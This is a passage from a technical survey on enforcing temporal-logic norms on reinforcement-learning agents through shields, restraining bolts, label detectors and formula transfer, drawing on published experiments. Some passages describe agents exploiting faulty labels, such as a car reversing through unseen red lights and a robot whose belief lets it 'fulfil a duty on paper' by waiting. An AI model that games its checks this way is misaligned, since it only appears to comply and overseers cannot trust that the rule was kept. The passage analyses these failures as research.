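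The robust shields kept the risk within the limit in every environment. With few samples, the agents earned less than they could have, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those earned under a shield with perfect knowledge. Agents whose shield treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards, but they frequently exceeded the risk limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

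These tests give limited evidence about moving a norm. The limit was 0.05 in ordinary Pac-Man but 0.5 in the slippery version, which allowed the ghost to catch Pac-Man in half of all games. Each evaluation also had only 15 episodes. An agent exactly at the 0.05 limit would fail in fewer than one of them on average, so the main evidence for the guarantee is the proof.

More samples narrow the intervals around the environment they came from, so a different environment is less likely to fall within them. A designer who wants one shield for several places could therefore choose wide intervals on purpose. For slip chances anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, a single shield could guarantee the limit of 0.3 on every ledge. But it would have to be computed for the worst case, 0.2, where two steps already have a risk of 0.36. The robot could then cross only ledges that are one step long, even where the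 real slip chance is 0.05 and three steps would have a risk of 0.14.

**Adaptive shields.** Other researchers update the model while the agent is running. Of the approaches Heck and colleagues list, some learn an approximate safety model alongside the policy, and others adjust an existing model to the data the agent observes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does the latter with a programming-language framework. Heck and colleagues say such methods could be combined with their own shields to give provable safety, but only if the updated model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

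*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents keep checking their models as they learn. In its example, a warehouse delivery robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, although the model has no data on the forklifts there. A verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. It should also reject risky changes to the policy if traffic changes and the safety margin shrinks. This would address the wet ledge directly, but the paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments.

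### When every action breaks a rule

Prohibitions suit shields well because they specify what the filter should remove. Shields can also enforce duties with deadlines. To get the merchant to the market before sunset, a shield would block any detour that would leave no guarantee of arriving in time. Whether this works depends on the map and on what the bandits can do. If the model allows bandits to hold up the merchant indefinitely on every road, no strategy guarantees success, so there is no winning region in which to keep the merchant.

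Conflicting norms cause the same problem. On the map where every road to the market crosses a dangerous area, the merchant cannot both avoid danger and arrive before sunset. The merchant loses the game from the first step, so the algorithm cannot produce a shield. Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirements in such cases, if possible. A restraining bolt can still produce a policy that breaks the less important norm.

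These shields are particularly unsuited to contrary-to-duty obligations, for the same reason that the pacifist merchant's two norms (stay out of danger, and unload if attacked there) could not share one compliance formula. If the model is wrong and the merchant ends up in danger despite the shield, the safety automaton is in its error state. No action can undo the violation, so the shield cannot allow any.

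Practical shields therefore need a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Pranger and Könighofer's software allows the actions with the lowest risk. This makes sense on a ledge, where a fall is likely but hasn't happened yet. For the merchant, the violation has already happened, so every action has a risk of 1 and the shield allows both unloading and fighting. The normative supervisor does better here because it compares how many rules each action would break.

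A shield can enforce such a follow-up duty if the designer makes it a separate rule. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did something similar in their grid with bombs. In one experiment, a robot that had stepped on a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step, with a probability of at least 0.99. This rule didn't forbid stepping on bombs. Another experiment did, with a risk limit of 0.5, but had no rule about medics, so the researchers never combined the prohibition with the duty that follows from breaking it.

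For the merchant, the separate rule would be □((at danger ∧ attack) → unload). A merchant under attack can always unload, so the filter always permits at least one action, and the rule applies whatever the goods are worth. As under weak compliance, though, the merchant has no reason to stay out of danger, so the norm against entering danger would need another device, such as a restraining bolt.

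## Recognising the norm's terms in a new environment

A shield can make a merchant unload when bandits attack only if it receives the label "attack" at the right moment. A restraining bolt's automaton and a normative supervisor's theorem prover also depend on labels. When the environment changes, the labelling function is usually the part that needs rewriting. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) notes that engineers have to build it by hand for each environment. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumed perfect detectors and conceded that this is unrealistic for many real problems. *PlatoLTL* (2026) still assumes correct labels, like most research on agents guided by temporal logic.

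Labels can fail in three ways. The program may compute a label wrongly, for example by returning "at market" when the camera shows a parked cart. The information it needs may be unavailable, as when bandits hide behind a hill. Or the program may compute the label correctly, but the label no longer means what the norm's author intended, as with "at market" on a day when the market is closed.

### How wrong labels weaken a penalty

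The normative bolt deducts points for what the labels show, which may differ from what the merchant did. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the bolt registers no violation when the merchant cuts a tree. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that it registers one when the merchant spares the tree. With a penalty of r, the merchant expects to lose (1 − m)r if it cuts and fr if it doesn't. Only the difference can deter it:

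(1 − m − f)r

With a penalty of 110 and both error rates, m and f, at 5%, the merchant loses an average of 104.5 points for cutting the tree and 5.5 for sparing it. The difference of 99 points is below the threshold of 103.14, so the merchant cuts the tree. The penalty would have to exceed 114.6 to prevent this. If m and f add up to 1 or more, no penalty is large enough.

Real detectors can be much worse. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model (a model that can answer questions about images), label pictures from three simulated environments. In GeoGrid, a grid with coloured circles and triangles, 99.6% of its labels were correct. In a scene where a robot arm operates a drawer and a window, the figure was 85.7%. The labels served tasks and not norms, but the published error figures make it possible to calculate how a penalty of 110 would act if it depended on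 one of them:

| Label | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | A penalty of 110 acts like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a circle | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 108 |
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 106 |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 9.9% | 32.8% | 63 |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 59.7% | 30.4% | 11 |

The window was fully open in 36% of the pictures, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 64% of the time, more often than the model.

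The calculation assumes that errors are random each time. Suppose instead that a detector works for every tree except birches, which make up 5% of the forest. A test would show the same 5% miss rate, but the merchant would never be penalised for cutting a birch, however high the penalty, so it would learn to cut them all.

### One wrong label and the rest of the episode

A wrong label affects only the current step when the norm is a plain ban on cutting trees, but its effect can last much longer when the automaton has to remember something. For example, while the duty to reach the market is in force, a single false "at market" label moves the automaton to "dormant". It then registers no violation at sunset, even if the merchant is still in the forest.

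Suppose the merchant spends 20 steps on the road, and at each step the detector has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting "at market". The duty then has only a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of still being in force at sundown, so the expected penalty for being late falls from 50 points to 18. With only five steps on the road, the same detector would leave an expected penalty of 39 points. The same error rate can weaken the penalty more on a larger map.

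Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured this effect by flipping each of GeoGrid's five labels at random. One rule was to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. The other was to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and never touch a triangle. They compared an agent that trusts every label with one that receives a belief, meaning a probability for each automaton state. The true labels determined whether an episode was a success:

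| Rule | Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong automaton state | Success, trusting labels | Success, with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all in order | 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| Visit all in order | 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| Visit all in order | 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |
| Avoid triangles | 0.5% | 11% | 82% | 90% |
| Avoid triangles | 2% | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| Avoid triangles | 5% | 64% | 42% | 79% |

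(The third column is for the agent that trusts every label.)

### Keeping several automaton states in play

To update a belief, a program considers every state the automaton could be in and every set of labels that could be true, and weighs each combination by how well it explains the detector's output. Knowledge about the environment helps the program allow for detector errors. Every object in GeoGrid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is probably an error. In a worked example by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the program gives a 6% probability that the agent has reached a red object after such a report, and 84% if the detector reports "red" and "circle" together.

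The belief also depends on how common a label is. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cells. When it fires, the probability of a coffee machine is only 65%, because a false alarm can happen in any of the other 106 cells. With one coffee machine in an office of the same size, the probability would be 48%.

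Someone who moves a belief-tracking device therefore also has to estimate the detector's error rates, the frequency of each label and which combinations of labels can occur. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong error rate. With 5% of labels flipped, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success on the ordering rule from 52% to zero.

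Beliefs can also go wrong when a program treats repeated observations as independent evidence. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* gives the example of a mining robot that has to deliver gold but can't reliably distinguish it from pyrite. The robot digs in a cell that has gold with a probability of 0.3. A second dig in the same cell reveals nothing new, but treating it as independent raises the estimated probability that the robot has found gold to 0.51, and after k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. In the experiments, the robot dug repeatedly in the same places and then left for the depot. A cleaning robot with the same kind of update stayed in the hall, where its belief that someone had already cleaned the kitchen rose with every step. If such a belief determined whether a robot had fulfilled a duty, the robot could fulfil it on paper just by waiting.

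The paper's most accurate method in every environment avoids this by training a neural network to predict the automaton state directly from everything the agent has observed. However, the network learns the states of one automaton, from 2,000 episodes in which the researchers knew the true states. Changing the norm or the environment would require new training data.

### Information that no detector has

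In another experiment in the same paper, a car has to fetch a package and bring it home without running a red light. The car's camera faces forward, so when the car reverses into the crossing, the light is out of view and better image recognition can't supply the missing label. The light is red less than half the time, so a program that has to output either "red" or "not red" will output "not red". The agent that relied on this label often reversed through red lights to save time.

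The training rewards came from the true labels and included a penalty for running the light. But the car received the penalty only on arriving home, and its automaton state didn't show that a violation had occurred. Agents with beliefs learned to face the light and wait for green. A designer could also forbid reversing into the crossing, since the car always has information about its own direction.

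The serving robot of De Giacomo and colleagues relies on its bolt to sense the guests' ages. If the robot moves to a venue where nobody checks ages, the formula and the robot may work as before, but the bolt has no data for computing whether a guest is a "minor".

### Correct labels with the wrong meaning

For the robot scene, Parac, Ardon and colleagues told the vision-language model that a partly open window doesn't count as open. That definition suits a robot whose task is to open the window completely. But if someone reused the label for the norm "never open the window during a storm", a robot could leave the window half open without a recorded violation. A test of the detector would not reveal the problem, because it would use the same definition and could show 100% accuracy.

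A term's meaning can also change while its detector stays the same. If a serving robot moves from a country where people can buy alcohol at 18 to one where they have to be 21, a program that reports everyone under 18 as a minor is still as accurate as before, but the bolt will now let the robot serve beer to a 19-year-old.

Some of these problems come from labels that name particular objects, such as Pac-Man's blue and orange ghosts. *FORM* (2025) describes automata whose rules refer to properties, such as "all yellow checkpoints", rather than to individual checkpoints. The researchers reused such an automaton when the number of yellow checkpoints rose to four and then to six, and continued training from the old policies. This helps when there are more objects of a known kind, but someone still has to decide whether an unfamiliar object belongs to that kind.

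### Learning labels from rewards

A labelling function can also be learned. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) keep the automaton fixed and train a neural network to recognise its labels. The network gives each observation a probability for every label. The program passes these probabilities through the automaton, written as a set of matrices, to predict the reward at each step. When the prediction differs from the actual reward, the program adjusts the network, so nobody has to label the images. In a small grid inspired by Minecraft, agents with learned labels earned almost as much as agents with the true ones, especially when they observed coordinates rather than images.

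However, rewards can't always distinguish one label from another. Suppose the task is to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, and the grid also contains a gem and empty cells. The network can assign the three task labels in any of six ways without changing the predicted rewards, for example by swapping "pickaxe" and "door". The gem and the empty cells don't affect the task, so the network can give each of them either of the two remaining labels, which makes four combinations. So 24 of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible assignments fit every possible run, and only one of them is correct.

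Umili and colleagues call the wrong assignments that still fit "unremovable reasoning shortcuts", because even unlimited data would not rule them out. Their algorithm found an average of 27 fitting assignments for tasks that involved only visits and 6 for tasks that also included things to avoid.

Swapping the two labels is harmless as long as the rule treats them alike, but it can cause errors when the norm base changes. Under Pac-Man's vegan norm, eating either ghost brings the same penalty, so a network cannot learn from these penalties which ghost is "blue". If someone later adds a permission to eat the blue ghost, it may be applied to the orange one.

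The timing of rewards also affects what the network can learn. If the agent gets a reward only after visiting all three places, the network learns that the last observation was a pickaxe, lava or a door, but not which. Umili and colleagues therefore gave partial rewards for progress. Penalties for rare violations would provide little information for the same reason, and an agent that never breaks a prohibition provides no examples of what it prohibits.

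Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, managed without partial rewards by training one labelling network on 10,000 formulas. A label that is interchangeable with another in one formula may have a different role in the next. In a Minecraft-like grid with a new layout in every episode, the network's accuracy levelled off within a million frames, about 5% of the training. It learned faster when the formulas included something to avoid, because violations gave it additional feedback. The agents then did almost as well as agents with the true labels:

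| Environment and task | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, visits in a partial order | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, visits while avoiding something | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Continuous plane, visits in a partial order | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Continuous plane, visits while avoiding something | −0.008 | 0.002 |

(The figures are average returns: 1 for satisfying the formula, −1 for making it impossible to satisfy and 0 otherwise.)

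In the last row, the labels were more than 95% accurate, but the agents failed even with the true labels, so labelling errors were not the main obstacle. The agents did handle longer formulas they had not seen before. But Pannacci and colleagues kept the appearance and dynamics of each environment the same, so they tested new rules with an existing labeller. Moving a norm to a new environment instead means using an existing rule with a new labeller.

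All of this also assumes that the rewards are correct. In the experiments, the simulator computed them from the true labels. In a new building, someone would have to recognise violations before the labeller can. It might be enough for a person to mark whole runs as compliant or not, which is much less work than labelling every image. *Time to Reason* (2026) trains an image classifier from such marks and gives the example of a factory rule that workers must not package a product until someone has inspected it. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns the automaton along with the labels, but then it no longer reuses the existing automaton, the one part that was easy to move.

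### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models make it easier to replace a labeller. For each environment, Parac, Ardon and colleagues wrote a short description of the scene and a question for each label, such as whether the agent's cell is on a red object. For the grid and the robot scene, they also gave the model one picture where the label was true and one where it was false. They then trained a small neural network on the answers, because querying the large model at every step would take too much computation. Labelling the pictures took about 30 GPU-hours for GeoGrid and 125 for a three-dimensional room.

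According to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, earlier methods needed either hand-labelled runs to learn from, as in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), or a labelling function taken from the environment's source code, as in *ARM-FM* (2025). In GeoGrid, agents trained with the vision-language model's answers did as well as agents whose labeller had learned from the true labels.

The small network was almost perfect in GeoGrid, better than the model whose labels it was trained on, probably because random errors average out in training. For the open window, its accuracy stayed at 58%, which suggests that the model made the same mistakes repeatedly. When the robot had to close and lock both the drawer and the window, it succeeded in 53% of episodes with the model's labels and 97% with the true labels. Another learning algorithm reached 92% with the model's labels, so how much poor labels hurt performance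 also depends on the agent.

None of these studies moved a finished automaton and its penalties to an environment that looks different and replaced only the labeller. The image-trained Pac-Man agents of Neufeld and colleagues got their labels directly from the game. Parac, Ardon and colleagues came closest. They used the rule "red before blue, blue before green" in both GeoGrid and the three-dimensional room, with new questions for the model, but they trained a new agent in each environment and did not present this as a test of transfer. The agents succeeded in 98% of episodes in the grid and 74% in the room. With the true labels, the figures were 99% and 74%, so the labeller did not cause the lower success rate in the room.

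Even here, the labels mean different things in the two environments. In the grid, "red" is true whenever the agent stands on a red object, but in the room it is true only at the moment the agent picks one up. An agent in the room that walks up to a blue box before touching anything red has therefore not yet broken the rule.

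## Keeping the formula while the map or dynamics change

If every label is correct on the new map and still means what the norm's author intended, the formula and its automaton can stay as they are, but the agent still needs a policy that complies with the norm there. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) argues that formulas carry over to new environments better than rewards do. It compares reinforcement learning to running a program, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the policy as the output. A good program should work on every input, but people often have to change reward values when the environment changes.

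### One rule and two slip chances

In their example, an agent can take two routes to its goal. The first always passes through a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table. On the second, the agent slips with probability p into a bad state it can never leave, and otherwise avoids bad states and reaches the goal. The agent should maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. That chance is 0 on the first route and 1 − p on the second, so the second route is better unless the agent is certain to slip.

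Suppose a designer expresses this with a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent take the second route, but when p is 0.3, no penalty does. The first route brings one step in a bad state, while the second brings an expected p(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5p discounted steps. At a slip chance of 0.3 that is 1.5 steps, so raising the penalty favors the first route.

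Littman and colleagues solve this by giving the agent one bit of memory that records whether it has already entered a bad state, so that only the first entry counts. The table shows the penalty that the designer needs with and without this memory:

| Slip chance | Chance of a clean run on the second route | Penalty if every bad step counts | Penalty if only the first counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | above 0.16 | above 0.09 |
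| 0.19 | 81% | above 3.04 | above 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 70% | none works | above 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 10% | none works | above 7.20 |

(Littman and colleagues give the 0.16 and the failure at 0.3. The other figures follow from the same inequality.)

The normative restraining bolt resets its automaton after each violation, so it belongs in the third column. Whether that is a fault depends on the norm. If staying among bandits forever is worse than walking past them once, every step among them should count. If the goal is to maximize the chance of never violating the norm, only the first violation should count. The formula ◇bad is the same in both cases, so anyone copying it to another agent must also copy the rule for resetting the automaton.

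Even with memory, the penalty still depends on the environment, as the last column shows. The fine for cutting wood likewise depended on the distance to the market. Littman and colleagues remove the penalty by writing the task into the formula, which becomes ¬bad U goal. The agent gets 1 point for satisfying the formula and no other reward, so the second route is better at every slip chance below 1. But norms usually apply to an agent that already has a task reward. Once the merchant also earns money for wood, someone has to weigh the formula against the money again.

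The researchers also use one formula on two maps. The formula requires the agent to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then to reach a green cell. On the second map, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue cells ends once it reaches red. The formula stays the same, but the researchers compute a new policy for each map from a complete model of that map.

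### "Always" over an endless run

Littman and colleagues point out a weakness in formulas too. Because ordinary LTL is evaluated over infinite runs, a tiny error in an estimated probability can make a useless policy look perfect.

Consider a robot that must always stay safe and has two options. With action A, which it repeats at every step, it stays safe each time with probability 1 − p. Action B is a single gamble that keeps it safe forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails at once. The table gives the chance that A satisfies the rule:

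| p | Endless run | 1,000 steps | "Always" that expires with probability 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |

B's chance is 0.5 in every column. Over an endless run, A is the best choice when p is 0 and the worst when p is anything else, even one in a billion. No finite number of trials can distinguish those two cases with certainty. Over 1,000 steps, A remains the better choice until p reaches about 0.0007, so a robot that mistakes one in a billion for zero loses almost nothing.

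The last column shows geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), the remedy of Littman and colleagues. Each temporal operator in GLTL has a small, fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Always safe" then means "safe until the operator expires", which takes about 1,000 steps on average in this example. A and B are equally good near p = 0.001, and small errors in p again have small effects.

### Which rules an agent can learn from finite experience

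*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) turned this observation into a theorem. It uses a standard criterion called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its transition probabilities.

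The theorem is that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next 100 steps" qualifies, but "always safe" and "eventually at the market" don't, because the violation or the visit could still come after any fixed number of steps.

The proof uses pairs of environments that look alike. In the simplest pair, the agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, both leave the agent where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has seen at least one of these transitions, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

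log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ at 0.1, that is 16 samples when p is 0.1, about 1,600 when p is 0.001, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Whatever number of samples a designer chooses in advance, some environment needs more. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising.

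This is a worst-case result, and Yang and colleagues list several ways around it. One is to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition, as some of the robust shields did. Because this assumption is about the environment, it needs checking again on every new map.

The theorem does not apply to norms in LTLf if every episode has a fixed maximum length. With a limit of 1,000 steps, for example, every formula is settled by step 1,000. But LTLf requires only that a run ends eventually, without limiting its length. If episodes can last arbitrarily long, "always safe" is about as sensitive to small probabilities as it is over infinite runs. Yang and colleagues class the 2019 work of De Giacomo and colleagues among approaches that give the temporal operators a different meaning, and leave the learnability of such objectives to future research.

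The training setup, not the formula, sets the limit on episode length, and this limit affects which policy is best. In the robot's case, the choice between A and B changes near p = 0.007 with a limit of 100 steps, near 0.0007 with 1,000, and near 0.00007 with 10,000. Moving the rule to a map with journeys ten times as long, and raising the limit to match, therefore makes the rule about ten times stricter, even though the formula stays the same.

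### What the reward loses

A restraining bolt turns a formula into rewards, and the agent maximises their discounted total rather than the chance of satisfying the formula. Agents can learn discounted rewards from finite experience, but the policy with the highest total may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can choose rewards that always make the two policies coincide.

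For endless runs, they prove that this is impossible even for "eventually reach the goal", and even if the rewards can depend on the entire history. Suppose the merchant has to reach the market eventually and gets 1 point on arrival. A direct road gets it there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a ravine. It can also walk to a landing and wait for a ferry. The ferry is certain to come eventually, so it is always the better way to satisfy the formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, the road is worth 0.9 points. Waiting is worth 0.98 if the ferry comes with probability 0.5 per step, but only 0.50 if it comes with probability 0.01. The merchant switches to the road when the ferry's chance per step falls below about 9%.

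A discount factor closer to 1 would help with this ferry, but that value would fail with a slower ferry. Several published methods have the same limitation. Alur and colleagues describe schemes that are correct once a parameter is large enough, but how large depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people pick a high value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls these schemes' objectives "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the true formula only at a limit that the parameters never reach.

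These theorems are less of a problem for norms with a fixed episode length. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps and the bolt gives its reward only at the end, every compliant run receives the same discounted reward from the bolt. If there is also no task reward, an agent that maximises its expected reward also maximises its chance of compliance. This no longer holds if episodes can end early, because the agent can then get a larger discounted reward by finishing sooner.

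Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward rather than a discounted total. For rules of the form "always" or "eventually", Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine that reads only labels and whose optimal policies are correct in every environment. They prove that no such machine exists for rules of the form "again and again" (□◇). *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later presented average-reward machines that work for all LTL formulas, but these read the environment's transitions as well as its labels. For some rules, then, a correct reward machine cannot rely on labels alone, which is what made the automaton easy to move between environments.

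### New formulas in a known environment

An agent can still reuse what it has learned, but most research on reuse changes the formula and keeps the environment, which is the opposite of moving a norm. Success with new formulas doesn't imply success in new environments. A robot that has explored a warehouse can visit its locations in a new order because it already knows where everything is, but that knowledge doesn't apply in another warehouse.

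**Reusable skills.** Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *LTL-Transfer*, divide trained policies into skills that an agent can recombine for a new formula:

1. The agent learns policies for a set of training formulas, with a separate sub-policy for each automaton state.
2. A program runs every sub-policy many times from every cell and records which automaton transition follows. It then stores skills, each with a condition that holds while the skill runs, a condition that holds when it ends, and its chance of success from each cell.
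3. For a new formula, the program builds the automaton and deletes every transition that no stored skill can safely bring about.
4. On the remaining paths to the final state, the agent uses the skill with the highest chance of success from its present cell. If the automaton doesn't advance, the program discards that skill and tries the next.
5. If no skill is left, the agent stops and reports failure.

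Step 3 depends on what counts as safe, and Liu and colleagues test two definitions. Under the strict one, every combination of labels that the skill's first condition allows must leave the new automaton in its current state, and every combination that its second condition allows must cause the intended transition. The relaxed definition requires only that each condition allow at least one combination with the required effect. It still rules out any skill whose conditions allow labels that would make the new formula impossible to satisfy.

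Suppose the agent has learned to fetch an axe, and the new formula forbids touching wood before it has one. The skill's first condition is just "no axe yet", which allows touching wood. The skill therefore fails the test under both definitions, and the agent doesn't set out. This is true even if there is no wood on its way, because the test compares formulas without using the map.

The experiments used four grids of 19 by 19 cells with nine types of object. After training on 50 formulas, the agent satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones and never made a formula impossible to satisfy. However, 300 of the 500 formulas don't strictly forbid doing things in the wrong order, so no action could make them impossible to satisfy. The absence of violations is therefore informative only for the other 200, where the success rate was lower. Movement was also deterministic, so the agent could not slip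 onto a forbidden cell.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with *LTL2Action* (2021), in which a neural network encodes the formula as an input to the agent's policy. Trained on the same 50 formulas, the LTL2Action agent made formulas impossible to satisfy about as often as an agent that moved at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since such networks normally train on far more formulas.

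The skills were also tried on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. It learned two delivery tasks in simulation and then carried out eight new ones in a mock household of 25 cells. For two further tasks, it had no safe combination of skills and, as intended, did not start.

A new map would require repeating most of this work. A skill is a policy for particular cells, so "fetch the axe" would lead to where the axe used to be. The skill would still pass the check in step 3, because its stored conditions haven't changed, but the path that once avoided wood might now cross it. Liu and colleagues say that the program has to compile the skills only once for a given domain, so it would have to compile them again for each new domain.

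**Policies that read the automaton.** An agent with an ordinary bolt receives the automaton's state as an arbitrary number or switch, so it has to train again when the rule changes. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead gives the agent a description of what the current state requires. It builds an automaton for the new formula, searches it for all paths that lead to lasting acceptance, and turns each path into a sequence of pairs. The first part of each pair lists the label combinations that advance the automaton along the path, and the second lists those that take it off the path. For example, "Reach yellow while avoiding blue, then reach green" becomes two pairs.

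During training, the agent practises many sequences of this kind without seeing a complete formula. Afterwards, it gets a formula, estimates the value of each sequence from its current position, and follows the best one until the automaton changes state. Suppose the agent may go to either green or yellow but must never touch blue. If blue surrounds the green region, the sequence through yellow has a higher value, so the agent goes to yellow even if green is closer.

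Jackermeier and Abate report that their agents satisfied new formulas more often and more quickly than earlier methods did. However, the network has learned avoidance, and no check enforces it. If every sequence is risky, the agent follows the least bad one, whereas the agent of Liu and colleagues would stop. The training also discounts every step, which favours fast solutions, and Jackermeier and Abate accept that this may slightly lower the chance of satisfying the formula. Giving up some reliability for speed is sensible for errands but questionable when the formula expresses a prohibition.

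Contrary-to-duty obligations are another problem, as they are for shields. After a violation, no path leads to acceptance, so the agent has no sequence to follow unless the designer switches it to a separate formula.

Later versions changed how the network reads each step. Ten labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and "red and not blue" is true in 256 of them. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) gives the network the short formula instead of a list of these combinations, and reports higher success rates than previous methods on new formulas. It also acknowledges that the labelling function may be unknown when the agent learns from images. A 2026 paper with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, added an attention mechanism that lets the agent consider later subgoals while pursuing the current one.

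Such policies suit a designer who expects norms to change often. The agent can respond to a new rule without retraining, as with a normative supervisor, and can also plan several steps ahead to comply with it. The rule still has to use labels from training, and the environment has to be like the one where the agent trained.

### A similar rule on another map

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) changes the map, but it also changes the rule slightly. A program infers the rule from good and bad runs, as with the 2020 bolt that learned from an expert's runs. The logic includes time limits, such as "reach the green region between steps 1 and 15 and stay there for 4 steps", so the automaton also has clocks.

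Xu and Topcu call a new task logically transferable if the formula inferred for it has the same temporal operators in the same arrangement as the old task's formula, or consists of several such formulas joined by "or". The times and places in the formulas may differ. If the task is transferable, the program can match the states, clocks and regions of the two automata.

The program uses this matching to choose which old Q-values the robot takes as a first guess. Suppose the robot is two cells west of the new green region and has not yet reached it. The program finds the cell two cells west of the old green region, with the matching automaton state and the closest clock readings, and copies the Q-values from there. The robot then continues to learn in the new environment. The guess is good if the surroundings are similar, but a wall on only one of the maps would make it misleading.

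In the first experiment, both grids had 9 by 9 cells but the regions were in different places. In the second, the robot moved from a 5-by-5 grid to a 7-by-7 one. It earned 100 points for each step in a green region but had to return regularly to a blue one. If it failed to return in time, it lost 800 points and the run ended. This requirement resembles a norm that limits a profitable activity. On the small grid, the robot had to return at least once every 8 steps for 25 steps. On the large grid, it had to return at least once every 10 steps for 40 steps, and it could choose either of two blue regions but had to keep returning to the same one.

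| Starting point in the new environment | First experiment: episodes to the best policy | Second: episodes to pass 1,000 points | Second: episodes to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, memory of the last five states | 834,590 | – | not within 2 million |
| Inferred formula | 13,850 | 1,540 | about 6,000 |
| Inferred formula and old Q-values | 2,220 | 610 | about 6,000 |

Most of the improvement came from the formula. On the larger map, the old Q-values gave the robot a faster start but didn't help it finish sooner. The counts appear to leave out the practice runs the program used to infer the formula, 10,000 in the first experiment and 1,000 in the second. Someone who already has a written norm wouldn't need those runs.

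The formula had to be accurate, though. In the second experiment, Xu and Topcu also tried a looser formula that fitted the recorded runs but put one of the blue regions in the wrong place. With this formula, the robot didn't find the best policy within two million episodes. The structure of the rule was correct, so the misplaced region was effectively an error in the labels.

The published results are rewards and learning times, so they don't show how often the robot broke the rule while learning on the larger map. This matters because a robot that needs 6,000 episodes to learn a new building may break many rules during that time.

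Two studies from earlier sections tested trained agents in new places without further training, with very different results. In the Minecraft-like grid of Pannacci and colleagues, whose layout changes every episode, agents with learned labels made the formula impossible to satisfy in at most about 0.5% of episodes, judging by the average return. The NormGym agents, which trained in a single café, rarely finished an errand elsewhere without a violation.

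The tasks and algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison, but the training may be part of the explanation. An agent that always trains in one café can rely on memorised positions, which isn't possible when the layout changes every episode. If a designer knows a norm must work on many maps, it makes sense to vary the map during training, even though this takes longer.

Varying the layout doesn't prepare an agent for different dynamics. Xu and Topcu's robot slipped with the same probability on both grids, and the physics of Pannacci and colleagues' grid never changed. An agent that has learned to pass one cell away from a hazard may keep that distance on every new map, even when the floor is wet and it needs more room.

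## Temporal rules enforced on language-model agents

The agents in earlier sections mostly chose from a short, fixed list of moves. An agent built on a large language model instead writes its next action as text. The action may be a robot command such as "grab book", or a tool call (a request to another program) such as "book flight" with a route and a fare class. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

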